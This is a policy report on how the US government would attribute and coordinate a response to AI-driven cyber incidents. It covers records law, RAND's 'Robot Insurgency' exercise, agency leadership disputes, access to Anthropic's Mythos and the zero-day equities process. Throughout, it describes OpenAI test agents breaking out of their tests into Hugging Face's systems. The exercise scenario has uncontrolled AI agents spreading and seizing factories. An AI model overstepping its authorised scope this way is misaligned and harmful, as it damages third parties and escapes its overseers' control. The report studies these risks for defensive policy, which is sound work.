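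In the researchers' tests, exact strings identified the right session almost every time when the operator wasn't trying to hide. Attackers could defeat this method by having software rewrite everything before the model sees it. For such cases, the researchers plant a combination of features that survives rewriting, such as a caller's mood and the subject of the call. They choose features the agent needs for its task, so removing them makes it less effective.

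The method could also help after an attack, because developers can search for any passage the agent read, provided it is long enough and unique in the period searched. Hugging Face could, in principle, have given developers an unusual error message from its own servers to search for. OpenAI would have found a match only if it had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. The method does not cover models that attackers run on their own machines, which include some of the most worrying cases.

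### Who in government can obtain the records

The FBI has the strongest powers to demand these records. Vatis explained that the government had put its cyber centre at the FBI because investigators could legally gather evidence from victims and the networks in between only under law-enforcement powers or, when they already knew a state was involved, under counterintelligence powers.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 still sets most of the rules for customers' records in criminal investigations. The table gives the main routes, with rough estimates of their speed.

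| Route | What the government gets | What it must show | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Whatever the company may lawfully share and chooses to | Nothing, though sharing customers' messages generally requires an exception, such as danger to life | Hours |
| Preservation request | Nothing yet, but the company must keep existing records for 90 days, renewable once | Nothing | The same day |
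| Subpoena | Account holder's name, payment details, login times and network addresses | Relevance to an investigation | Days |
| Court order | Other account records | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Days |
| Search warrant | Contents, such as prompts and the model's replies | Probable cause | Hours for an urgent warrant, often longer for the data |
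| National security letter | Basic account and billing records | FBI certification of relevance to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying | Days |

Congress wrote the Act with email and stored files in mind, and how it applies to AI developers is not always clear. A careful investigator would get a warrant for a customer's prompts. Records of a developer's own tests are simpler to obtain because there is no customer whose privacy the Act protects. OpenAI could have given the FBI its test logs voluntarily, and a grand jury could have subpoenaed them.

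Knowing which company to ask is the harder problem. Investigators can send preservation requests to every large developer and cloud provider, but a judge is unlikely to approve a warrant for all their customers' prompts. Investigators also have to guess who or what is behind the threat to choose a legal route, because a national security letter requires a link to foreign spying or international terrorism, and the ordinary routes are meant for possible crimes.

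Other agencies mostly have to request records rather than demand them. CISA has a narrow power to subpoena information that identifies the owners of vulnerable devices, but it cannot use that power to obtain an attacker's prompts. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI ten days after it named its models to ask how it secured and monitored its tests. As the minority party, they could not compel an answer. American investigators usually depend on a foreign government or company for records held abroad. During Solar Sunrise, federal agents flew to Israel to get help with the evidence there. China would probably be much less helpful if the evidence pointed to one of its developers.

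Companies that run models and also investigate attacks can avoid some of these delays. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) draws on its use of Gemini, Google's AI model, and on the company's work with attack victims, so Google has both sides of some cases before any agency asks for records. The government then depends on what Google decides to share.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND began testing how much attribution matters to decisions at the top of government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Each run had 11 to 14 players and was designed to last two hours. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national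 security adviser.

In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, for no known reason.

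Players who suspected China called the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, particularly in the Taiwan Strait. Those who thought terrorists were responsible wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an uncontrolled AI was to blame, players wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Fear of further attacks also made players favour more aggressive action, though they still didn't know whom to act against.

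The exercise is good evidence that attribution would shape the choice. Players in all four runs discussed attribution and found that their options depended on it. The exercise also showed things officials would want but might not have, such as a quick way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

RAND's exercise can't show how likely such an attack is or what a real president would do. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They had no careers or lives at stake, and they discussed courses of action that RAND's staff supplied. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and those options between runs, so differences between the groups are hard to interpret.

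The scenario's designers told the players after a week who or what was behind the attack, so the exercise provides no evidence that real investigators could find out that quickly. RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to analyse and attribute the attack rapidly, which could help show how much rapid attribution would improve their decisions.

### When waiting is worth the cost

An example with invented numbers shows how officials could weigh delay against the risk of blaming the wrong country. Suppose they suspect a particular state and must decide whether to retaliate today or wait a day for evidence that will settle whether it is guilty, leaving aside whether the law would allow retaliation. Retaliating today causes 0 units of harm if the state is guilty and 100 if it is not. Waiting causes 20 units either way, because the attack continues.

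If *p* is the probability that the state is guilty, retaliating now has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − *p*). That is 30 at 70 percent confidence, so waiting is better, and 10 at 90 percent, so retaliating is better. The two options are equal at 80 percent, and waiting is better below that.

The threshold falls as waiting becomes more expensive:

| Cost of waiting a day | Waiting is better if confidence is below |
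|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 100 | Never better |

In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the harm from waiting to the harm from wrongful retaliation. If attacking an innocent state could start a major war, 100 is too low a value for the harm from wrongful retaliation. If that value were 1,000 and the harm from waiting were still 20, officials would need to be 98 percent confident before acting.

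Slow evidence, however, lowers the threshold for striking. If each day brings an even chance of an answer, officials will wait two days on average, the harm from waiting will be 40, and the threshold will drop from 80 to 60 percent. Waiting five days, the time between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement, would bring the harm to 100, as much as striking an innocent country. Faster access to developers' records could therefore prevent a wrongful attack even if investigators eventually reached the same conclusion.

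The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of guilt. In February 1998, an official looking at the troop movements and the Emirnet traffic could easily have been more than 80 percent sure that Iraq was responsible. Following the rule would then have meant striking Iraq for something teenagers had done. Officials should be especially wary when their confidence rests on clues that an AI agent could fake or produce by accident.

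They can also reduce the harm done while they wait. If emergency measures cut the daily harm from 20 to 5, the threshold rises from 80 to 95 percent. RAND's players looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Replacing stolen credentials and saving the victims' logs also make sense whether the culprit is a state, a gang, a developer's test or an agent that nobody controls.

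Some of these measures could harm bystanders. Isolating a data centre, for example, could cut off a hospital that depends on it, and players in RAND's exercise did not know which systems to shut down first or whether the government could coordinate a large shutdown. Preservation requests to developers and cloud providers carry much less risk, and the FBI can send them on the first day without going to a judge. The requests should cover the developers' own tests as well as their customers' accounts.

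## Putting one agency in charge

The FBI can send preservation requests on its own, but isolating a data centre would involve several agencies, and they might disagree about whether to do it. Directive 41 gives each line of effort a lead agency but puts no agency over all of them.

### How the government chooses a lead

Officials first rate an incident on a scale from 0 to 5, and anything at level 3 ("high") or above counts as significant. The levels depend mainly on likely harm, but the scale also has a column for the "intended consequence", such as stealing data or destroying equipment. If AI agents broke in without being told to, nobody would have intended a consequence, so officials would have to rate the incident on harm alone.

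Under the annex to Directive 41, the National Security Council's senior committees or the Cyber Response Group can order a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to form, and two or more agencies can ask for one. A group must also form if a significant incident hits a company on Homeland Security's list of companies whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. The group includes the lead agencies for threat response, asset response and intelligence support, and the agency responsible for the affected industry. The group closes when the response no longer needs more than one agency.

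This worked as designed in December 2020, after Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in SolarWinds software updates. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a group within days of the discovery. The victims included federal departments and the culprit looked like a foreign state, so each agency could see why it was involved.

An intrusion that nobody instructed could easily fail to start the procedure, because agencies are unlikely to ask for a group if each thinks the event falls outside its remit. The Hugging Face intrusion probably would not have reached level 3 anyway, since the agents accessed only five customer datasets. But the companies took a week after the attack ended to work out that OpenAI's own tests had caused it, and a government lead would have been most useful during that week.

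A separate 2021 law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a significant incident after consulting the National Cyber Director. The declaration lasts up to 120 days and can open a special fund to help victims. CISA then coordinates asset response, but the declaration does not give it command over the FBI or the military.

### The national plan

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan explains how federal agencies, states and companies should fit into this system. CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* dates the current version to December 2016, before CISA existed. CISA spent 2024 updating the plan with a planning team from 60 organisations, according to its *New and Noteworthy An Update on the National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024). It published a draft that December, and public comments closed in February 2025. No final version seems to have followed,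 so the 2016 plan is probably still in force.

The draft would not have put anyone in overall charge. According to CADE's *US CISA unveils draft update to National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, it keeps four lines of effort: three led by federal agencies, and a fourth for the victim's own response.

CISA can coordinate other agencies but not command them because of its position in the government. Its director answers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the FBI's to the Attorney General, and the NSA's to the Secretary of Defense. Only the president is above all three. The agencies' aims can also conflict. The FBI may want to leave a hijacked server running to watch the intruder, while CISA wants it shut off before the damage spreads. If they can't agree, the dispute goes up to the Cyber Response Group and then to more senior committees. CSIS describes the coordination group itself as an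 informal forum.

### Eligible Receiver 97

The armed forces once had the same problem on their own networks. In June 1997, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97 without warning the units involved. An NSA team played hackers working for North Korea and used only techniques and software that anyone could find online. Within days it broke into systems at Pacific Command and the Pentagon's main command centre. It could forge messages between commanders, who then could not be sure which orders were real.

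The exercise exposed weak passwords and careless staff. It also showed that no officer was responsible for defending the military's networks as a whole, since each service looked after its own. The Solar Sunrise intrusions exposed the same gap eight months later, when the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, reportedly asked a room full of officials who was in charge and got no answer.

In December 1998 the Pentagon set up a small joint task force with the power to direct as well as coordinate the defence of all military networks. The task force, a forerunner of Cyber Command, took 18 months to create, even with a successful exercise and a real intrusion as evidence of the need for it.

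The Pentagon could solve the problem this way because the Secretary of Defense already controlled every network involved and only had to delegate that control. No official has similar control over banks, hospitals and AI developers, so putting CISA in charge of other agencies would not give it control of most of the computers at risk.

### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021, a ransomware gang called DarkSide locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution, which cut off nearly half the fuel supply to the East Coast. Colonial called the FBI that day, and the FBI brought in CISA.

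Four days later, CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told a Senate committee that he did not think Colonial would have contacted CISA if the FBI had not. CISA was still waiting for technical details it could use to protect other companies. The FBI's work went faster. Agents traced the ransom, and within a month the Justice Department had recovered about 64 of the 75 bitcoins Colonial paid.

The FBI would probably have been good at tracing the money no matter which agency had heard about the attack first. But other pipeline operators needed to know how the gang had got in, and CISA was responsible for telling them. Three weeks after the attack, the government ordered major pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours.

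The White House put the Energy Department in charge of the overall response, although the Transportation Security Administration, part of Homeland Security, regulated pipeline security. This was sensible because the main danger by then was a fuel shortage. The choice also shows that a president can quickly name a lead agency without a new law, provided officials can see what kind of problem they have.

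The first report of an incident involving an AI agent could go to almost any agency. A developer might call the officials who test its models, while a victim might call the FBI, as Hugging Face did. Each agency could then start work on its own part of the same incident.

### The contest inside the White House

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director, which a commission on cyber policy had recommended in 2020, so that someone close to the president would sort out such problems. But Frazier quotes an early assessment by John Costello and Mark Montgomery that the office had "functions and responsibilities but few authorities" beyond those the president already held. The director also shares the job of advising the president with the National Security Council's own cyber director, according to Dark Reading's *President Trump to Nominate Former RNC Official as National Cyber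 Director*.

Anthropic's Mythos tested this arrangement in spring 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed hardest for action. According to Politico reporting that Frazier cites, he worried that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure. Officials drafted an executive order on cyber defence and the testing of AI models before release.

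In May, Trump withdrew the draft order hours before a planned signing ceremony, reportedly at the urging of David Sacks, who had already left his post as the White House's AI and crypto adviser. Sacks argued that developers were already cooperating with the government and that the order could slow American companies in their race with China. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance that Trump would withdraw it.

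Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Frazier's article appeared. The order divided the main cyber tasks among the NSA, CISA and the Treasury, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Frazier doubted that Cairncross's office was driving the response to Mythos. A Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times later reported that Cairncross had helped lead that response and had implemented the June order. These accounts differ partly because Frazier wrote before Cairncross had an order to implement. Still, Trump had reportedly dropped the order's first draft on the advice of his former AI adviser without telling Cairncross, whose job was to coordinate cyber policy.

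#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, whose name uses his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

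Clayton's office leads intelligence support in a major incident, but none of the four runs an agency that helps companies under attack repair their networks. Trump told the task force to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure providers, which is much of CISA's everyday work. Yet CISA was absent from the announcement and was still missing from public discussion of the group a month later. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

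CISA was meanwhile also planning to lead. Its October strategy includes "leading national analysis and coordination" to secure new technologies such as superintelligence, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026). A company whose AI agents had escaped could therefore reasonably think either body was the right one to call.

Judging by its reported charter, the force seems more like an advisory panel than an incident team. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it must report on topics from water supplies to civil liberties and consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The vice president and the defence secretary are members, and Sacks is an outside participant. Representative Lori Trahan complained that Congress had not authorised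 the group. Without that authorisation, the force can use only powers that its members' agencies or the president already have, even in an emergency.

#### Cairncross's removal

Trump removed Cairncross on 19 November, after a string of outages. Microsoft's services had been down for almost a day, and a nationwide halt had disrupted more than 18,000 flights, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration has replaced its cybersecurity chief*. "I didn't think he was good enough," Trump told reporters, as quoted in The National's *Trump didn't think fired US cyber director Sean Cairncross was 'good enough'* (2026). Cairncross had come from Republican politics and had told senators at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cybersecurity.

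Cairncross's lack of expertise probably weakened him. Officials and people in industry had doubted for months that he could lead on such a technical subject. But the Journal attributed the outages to patches for flaws that AI had found, and Cairncross had no power to make companies or agencies install patches in a safe order. A more expert director would lack that power too.

Trump first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. Four days later he decided to nominate her for the permanent job. Starks (2026) explains in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* that the same person can't be both acting director and nominee, so Clayton took over the acting role.

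### Who holds which role

The table shows who held the main posts in early December 2026.

| Post | Holder | Part in a major AI-driven incident |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Director | Jay Clayton, acting; Kirsten Davies, nominee and senior adviser | Coordinates policy; probably chairs the Cyber Response Group |
| Director of National Intelligence | Jay Clayton | Leads intelligence support |
| Super Intelligence Force, chair | Jay Clayton | Advises on AI risks; no defined role in an incident |
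| CISA director | Nick Andersen, acting; Michael LoSapio, nominee | Leads asset response |
| FBI director | Kash Patel | Leads threat response, for the Justice Department |
| NSA director and head of Cyber Command | General Joshua Rudd | Protects national security systems; military operations if ordered |
| National security adviser | Marco Rubio, also secretary of state | Brings disputes to the president |
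| Treasury secretary | Scott Bessent | Runs the clearinghouse for software flaws |

Clayton comes closest to being in charge, at least formally. He has worked on AI and cybersecurity with most of the relevant bodies, including ONCD, the NSA and the Treasury, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. CISA was not on a White House official's list of those bodies. Holding three posts could help him settle disputes quickly. However, he also runs one of the agencies whose disputes he would settle, and he would have to do all three jobs at once if the incident coincided with a foreign crisis.

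Temporary arrangements like this have become common. Starks reports that Bill Pulte, who also ran the federal housing finance regulator, was acting Director of National Intelligence from June to August 2026. He was therefore running the lead agency for intelligence support when the Hugging Face intrusion happened in July. LoSapio is unlikely to replace Andersen soon, because several senators have placed holds on LoSapio's nomination that could delay it into 2027.

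The White House's plan to bring ONCD under the National Security Council and Homeland Security Council could reduce the overlap between rival cyber advisers, but it could also leave the National Cyber Director less independent than Congress intended. ONCD was still working with other agencies in December, when it issued a joint statement with the NSA and CISA on AI's threat to cryptography, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

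### Proposed repairs

#### A legal lead for the cyber director

Frazier wants Congress to strengthen the National Cyber Director on the model of the US Trade Representative. The State Department led trade negotiations until Congress, worried that diplomacy was shaping trade policy, created a special representative in 1962. The post gained funding and powers over the next two decades, and the law now gives the representative "primary responsibility" for trade policy. Frazier would give the National Cyber Director the same responsibility for national cyber strategy, and "lead responsibility" for planning and carrying out the response to emerging cyber risks.

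The proposal's shared strategy would be easier to adopt than its central control of the response, because agencies can share a strategy without giving up control of their staff. Carrying out a response involves search warrants, intelligence operations and possibly military force. Congress would have to say whether the director could overrule the Attorney General about a warrant, and it would have good reasons not to grant that power. An office of 85 people could decide which agency acts first, but it couldn't run the operation.

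#### Control over budgets

The commission that recommended creating ONCD has also urged Congress to let the office oversee cyber spending across the government. ONCD's director can currently review agencies' budget proposals and advise on them. The director of the White House drug policy office can go further and formally refuse to certify an agency's drug-control budget as adequate.

Similar power would help the National Cyber Director prepare for AI-driven incidents. The director could insist, for example, that the FBI fund staff who can read an AI agent's logs. The power would be almost useless once an intrusion had begun, since budgets take months to change.

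#### A room for the coordination group

Faulhaber proposes a physical operations centre where the coordination group would work in an emergency, mainly because a large AI-driven attack could disrupt the networks officials would otherwise use to talk to each other. CISA, the FBI, the Energy Department, the armed forces, intelligence agencies and state and local governments would send people. He suggests building on CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which already brings agencies and companies together.

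Officials have practical reasons to want an operations centre like this. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, said that agencies could no longer respond to huge incidents by "sharing emails and phone calls and PDF files", according to FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’*. A centre would speed up the exchange of evidence, and a president could probably set one up without changing any agency's legal powers. But because those powers would stay the same, the centre wouldn't settle disagreements between agencies. Faulhaber therefore also wants a lead organisation with more authority, perhaps CISA.

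#### A permanent lead for AI incidents

The government could also name one official in advance to take charge of AI incidents that don't clearly belong to any agency. The official would need a small team from the FBI, CISA and the centre that tests AI models. They would lead the response until investigators knew what had happened. The FBI would take over if a gang turned out to be responsible, but if a developer's test had escaped, the team could stay until someone found the cause.

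Of the four repairs, this one best fits an intrusion that nobody ordered, because it would apply from the first day and at a lower threshold than level 3. In July, such an official could have asked every large developer to check its tests as soon as Hugging Face reported an attack by AI agents. OpenAI might have refused or checked poorly, but its tests were still running at the time.

The criteria for involving the team would have to be narrow. Ordinary criminals already use AI agents, so a team responsible for every attack involving AI would soon be handling much of the country's cybercrime. It would be better for the team to work on an attack only while investigators have not found a person directing the agents.

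A related proposal would give CISA a standing relationship with AI developers. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that recommends adding AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors, with CISA as the lead agency. Developers would then know which agency to contact. But the proposal is meant to protect models and data centres from attacks, and in the Hugging Face case the attack came from an AI developer.

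### Objections to a single lead

Presidents work through people they trust, whatever their legal titles. Costello and Montgomery said at the start that ONCD's influence depends on the director's closeness to the president. The order withdrawn in May supports their view. A law giving Cairncross primary responsibility would not have stopped Trump from taking advice from Sacks.

The trade model has the same weakness. In 2025 Bessent led American trade talks with China, although the law makes the Trade Representative the country's chief trade negotiator. The representative still took part and had a permanent staff who knew the subject. A legal role can keep an office involved and give Congress someone to question even when the president prefers another adviser.

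Each new coordinator can also add a layer of consultation. Since 2021 Washington has added a National Cyber Director and a Super Intelligence Force, and it now plans to put the Director under two White House councils. If an AI incident lead had to consult all of them before acting, the new post would slow the response. The post would be worth creating only if the lead could act first and report to them afterwards, at least on reversible steps such as preserving logs and warning possible victims.

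The objection about concentration is harder to answer. When several agencies watch for threats, one may notice what another misses. If a single lead agency wrongly decided an incident was minor, every other agency could stand down. The lead agency could also lose its staff, as CISA did in 2025, or be hit by the attack itself. *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* (Matishak, 2026) notes that November's leadership changes came amid reports of a hack involving an FBI crime database.

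One safeguard is to give the lead a deputy from a different agency, with separate communications and the authority to take over. Other agencies should also stay free to investigate and warn people even if the lead disagrees. The lead's decision would bind them only when two responses are incompatible, such as watching a server and switching it off. A president could write most of this into Directive 41 without waiting for Congress, but requiring an AI developer to answer the lead's questions would take a new law.

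## Joining cyber defence and cyber warfare

Whoever leads the response to an AI-driven incident will need people who defend networks and people who break into them. Their skills overlap heavily because both spend much of their time looking for flaws in the same software. Yet CISA does most of the government's civilian defence, while the NSA and Cyber Command carry out most of its hacking. Law, information, incentives and status keep the two groups apart.

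### Four parts of the divide

American law keeps the military and the foreign-intelligence agencies out of most domestic networks. The NSA usually needs a court order to target anyone inside the United States, and Cyber Command's powers under Title 10 apply mainly abroad. Many of these limits date from the 1970s, after a Senate inquiry revealed that the NSA had been reading Americans' telegrams and keeping watch lists that included anti-war protesters. CISA works inside the country but can't look into a private company's network without the company's permission. An intruder who rents a server in Virginia can therefore go unseen by both the NSA and CISA.

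Secrecy makes information hard to share even where the law allows it. Much of what the NSA knows is classified because disclosing it would reveal how the agency learned it, and few people at a water utility have a security clearance. The NSA also loses a source when defenders expel an intruder the agency is watching. Spies and soldiers can face the same conflict between watching an adversary and disrupting it. In 2008, military hackers shut down an online forum that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to monitor extremists, as Ellen Nakashima reported in The Washington Post in 2010. Commanders believed that extremists were using the forum to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq, while the CIA objected that it would lose valuable intelligence. The operation also accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers, some of them in Texas.

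Watching an intruder is less useful when it is an AI agent that nobody sent, because there is no foreign service behind the intrusion to learn about. Watching can also be more harmful, because the agent can spread quickly in the meantime. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours.

The two sides also have conflicting interests in software flaws, because a repair that protects users makes the flaw useless to an attacker. The NSA reportedly used a Windows flaw for more than five years through a tool called EternalBlue, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In May, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware to computers that had not installed the patch, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA does sometimes disclose flaws that would be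 valuable for spying, as it did in January 2020 when it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates.

*What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021), by Rebecca Slayton, a historian of technology at Cornell, traces a less obvious division, the difference in status between two kinds of cyber work. The military came to regard work on threats, such as hunting or attacking an opponent, as fighting, and much of the work on vulnerabilities, such as patching and configuring machines, as technical support. Defenders contributed to this in the 1990s when they sought authority by presenting network defence as a form of combat, which helped those who hunted intruders in systems more than those who maintained them. The Pentagon set up its first task force for network defence in 1998, and within three years the task force had taken on attack as well.

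This attitude is still visible. *Future of Cybersecurity* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's first chief AI officer, said the point of the military, at some scale, was "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous". He was describing the risks of military missions, so the remark doesn't show that he undervalues defence. But in spring 2026 Cyber Command had an AI chief and its first dedicated money for AI programmes, while CISA's chief AI officer post was vacant.

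### Buckshot Yankee and the founding of Cyber Command

In 2008, someone plugged an infected USB drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on the drive. The code spread through US Central Command's classified and unclassified networks, in what Lynn called the most significant breach of American military computers up to that time. The Pentagon named its response Operation Buckshot Yankee.

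Offensive hacking skills were useful for defence. NSA analysts noticed the code trying to contact its makers for instructions. According to a later article by Nakashima, they reasoned that they could reply with an order to shut down, and got help from the NSA's hackers. The military also banned USB drives for a time, and the clean-up took more than a year.

The military's offensive unit proposed neutralising the code on computers outside military networks, including some in other countries. Senior officials refused because they judged that the intrusion was espionage and did not justify such an aggressive response. The same proposal would be harder to judge if the code were an AI agent with no government behind it.

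At the time, one military organisation defended the Pentagon's networks and another prepared attacks. Buckshot Yankee strengthened the case for combining them. Defence Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009, and it began work in May 2010 next to the NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, became Cyber Command's first commander. Every commander since has also directed the NSA, an arrangement known as the dual hat.

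The new command combined attack and defence only for the military's own networks. Homeland Security remained responsible for protecting civilian agencies' networks, and companies remained responsible for protecting their own.

### What the NSA could not see in SolarWinds

The Russian officers behind the SolarWinds intrusion took advantage of that boundary. About 18,000 organisations installed the infected update in 2020, and the intruders then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. They often controlled their malware from servers inside the United States, where the connections looked ordinary and the NSA could not freely monitor them.

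General Paul Nakasone, who then led the NSA and Cyber Command, told senators in March 2021 that the government's problem was that it couldn't see all the evidence of foreign hacking, not that it failed to piece the evidence together. He said foreign hackers knew this and could finish their work before investigators obtained a warrant. The Biden administration still decided not to seek authority for the NSA to monitor domestic networks.

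The legal boundary explains only part of the failure. The NSA could legally spy on the Russian service abroad but gave no warning that stopped the operation. Homeland Security had authority to monitor traffic entering civilian agencies, but its sensors were designed mainly to detect known threats and missed this one. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own tools.

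AI agents could make the blind spot larger because they can rent or hijack machines in several countries and switch between them in minutes. But letting the NSA watch domestic traffic might not have exposed the Hugging Face intrusion. The best evidence was in OpenAI's own test records, and a subpoena or a duty to report would have been a less intrusive way to get it.

### Which agencies got Mythos first

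Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that the NSA was one of them, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department's testing centre had reportedly been trying the model too. CISA had no access, according to two sources in Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, even though Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model's capabilities.

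The gap lasted about two months. Sabin reported that CISA still lacked the model on 28 April. On 11 June, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) described the question as undecided. But the following week, Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the agency had received full access about a week earlier, or around 10 June. CISA still had no clear guidance from the National Cyber Director's office on how to use the model.

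By 6 July, a CISA team was using Mythos to scan government code and had already found many flaws, according to Reuters' *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*. Reuters could not establish how serious they were. CISA could have started looking for them in April, so if some were serious, the delay mattered.

The NSA had Mythos before CISA did, but this is weak evidence that the government equipped its attackers before its defenders. The NSA also does defensive work, and nobody outside the government knew how it was using the model in April. Most other organisations with access were using it to check their own networks. The Commerce Department's centre, which doesn't carry out attacks, also had the model before CISA did.

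The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic explains the order of access even less well, since it should have delayed the NSA more than CISA. It may still have slowed access for all agencies by making the company politically awkward to deal with. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the White House was negotiating wider federal use in mid-April while efforts to blacklist the company continued.

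CISA's weakness probably mattered, since a fully staffed agency might have pressed harder for access. But Axios found it unclear whether the agency's turmoil had played any part.

The best-supported explanation is a bottleneck at the White House, which could have arisen without anyone preferring attack to defence. The National Cyber Director and the Treasury were negotiating access for civilian agencies, and CISA had to wait for the result. Other agencies had the same trouble. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that technology chiefs across the government did not know how they were supposed to obtain or use the model.

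The divide probably contributed indirectly. The NSA had classified computers to test such a model on and many people who knew how to use it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes it as the only federal agency with enough skilled staff to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. That is too strong if it implies that the Commerce Department's centre can't test models at all, but the NSA is far larger. An agency with that advantage will usually be among the first to get a new tool unless a rule requires that defenders get it at the same time.

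### Deciding whether to keep a zero-day

When a government agency finds a zero-day, officials have to decide whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw for spying, police work or military operations. They use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the agencies' competing interests. The White House published its current charter in November 2017. A typical case goes through these steps:

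1. An agency finds or acquires a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It sends a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their work.
3. If any of them disagrees with the recommendation, their specialists have about a week to look for a compromise.
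4. The Equities Review Board decides. It has members from ten parts of the government, including Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the CIA, and normally meets once a month. If the members can't agree, they vote.
5. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council's senior committees.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

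The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. It weighs these risks against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. It also considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations.

Some flaws never reach the board, sometimes because a foreign partner or a seller forbids the government to share the details. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into the locked iPhone of a gunman from the San Bernardino attack, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

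#### Whether the process can handle AI's output

The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, ten of which the board had first considered in earlier years, according to a report to Congress that Senator Ron Wyden released. The number it kept is secret, but the NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. If the board now discloses a similar share, it handles a few dozen cases a year.

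Mythos had found thousands of zero-days by May 2026, as Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* noted. Companies found most of these during defensive work and could report them directly to vendors, so the board did not need to see them. But a government agency can run the same kind of model. If agencies submitted 2,000 flaws a year and the board spent five minutes on each, its monthly meetings would each last about 14 hours. Five minutes is also hardly enough to discuss a flaw in the software that runs a power station.

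Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said in May that the government would not be able to keep up with the flaws AI discovers "using traditional mechanisms". He was referring to the mechanisms for finding, disclosing and repairing flaws in general, but the equities process is one of the slowest of them.

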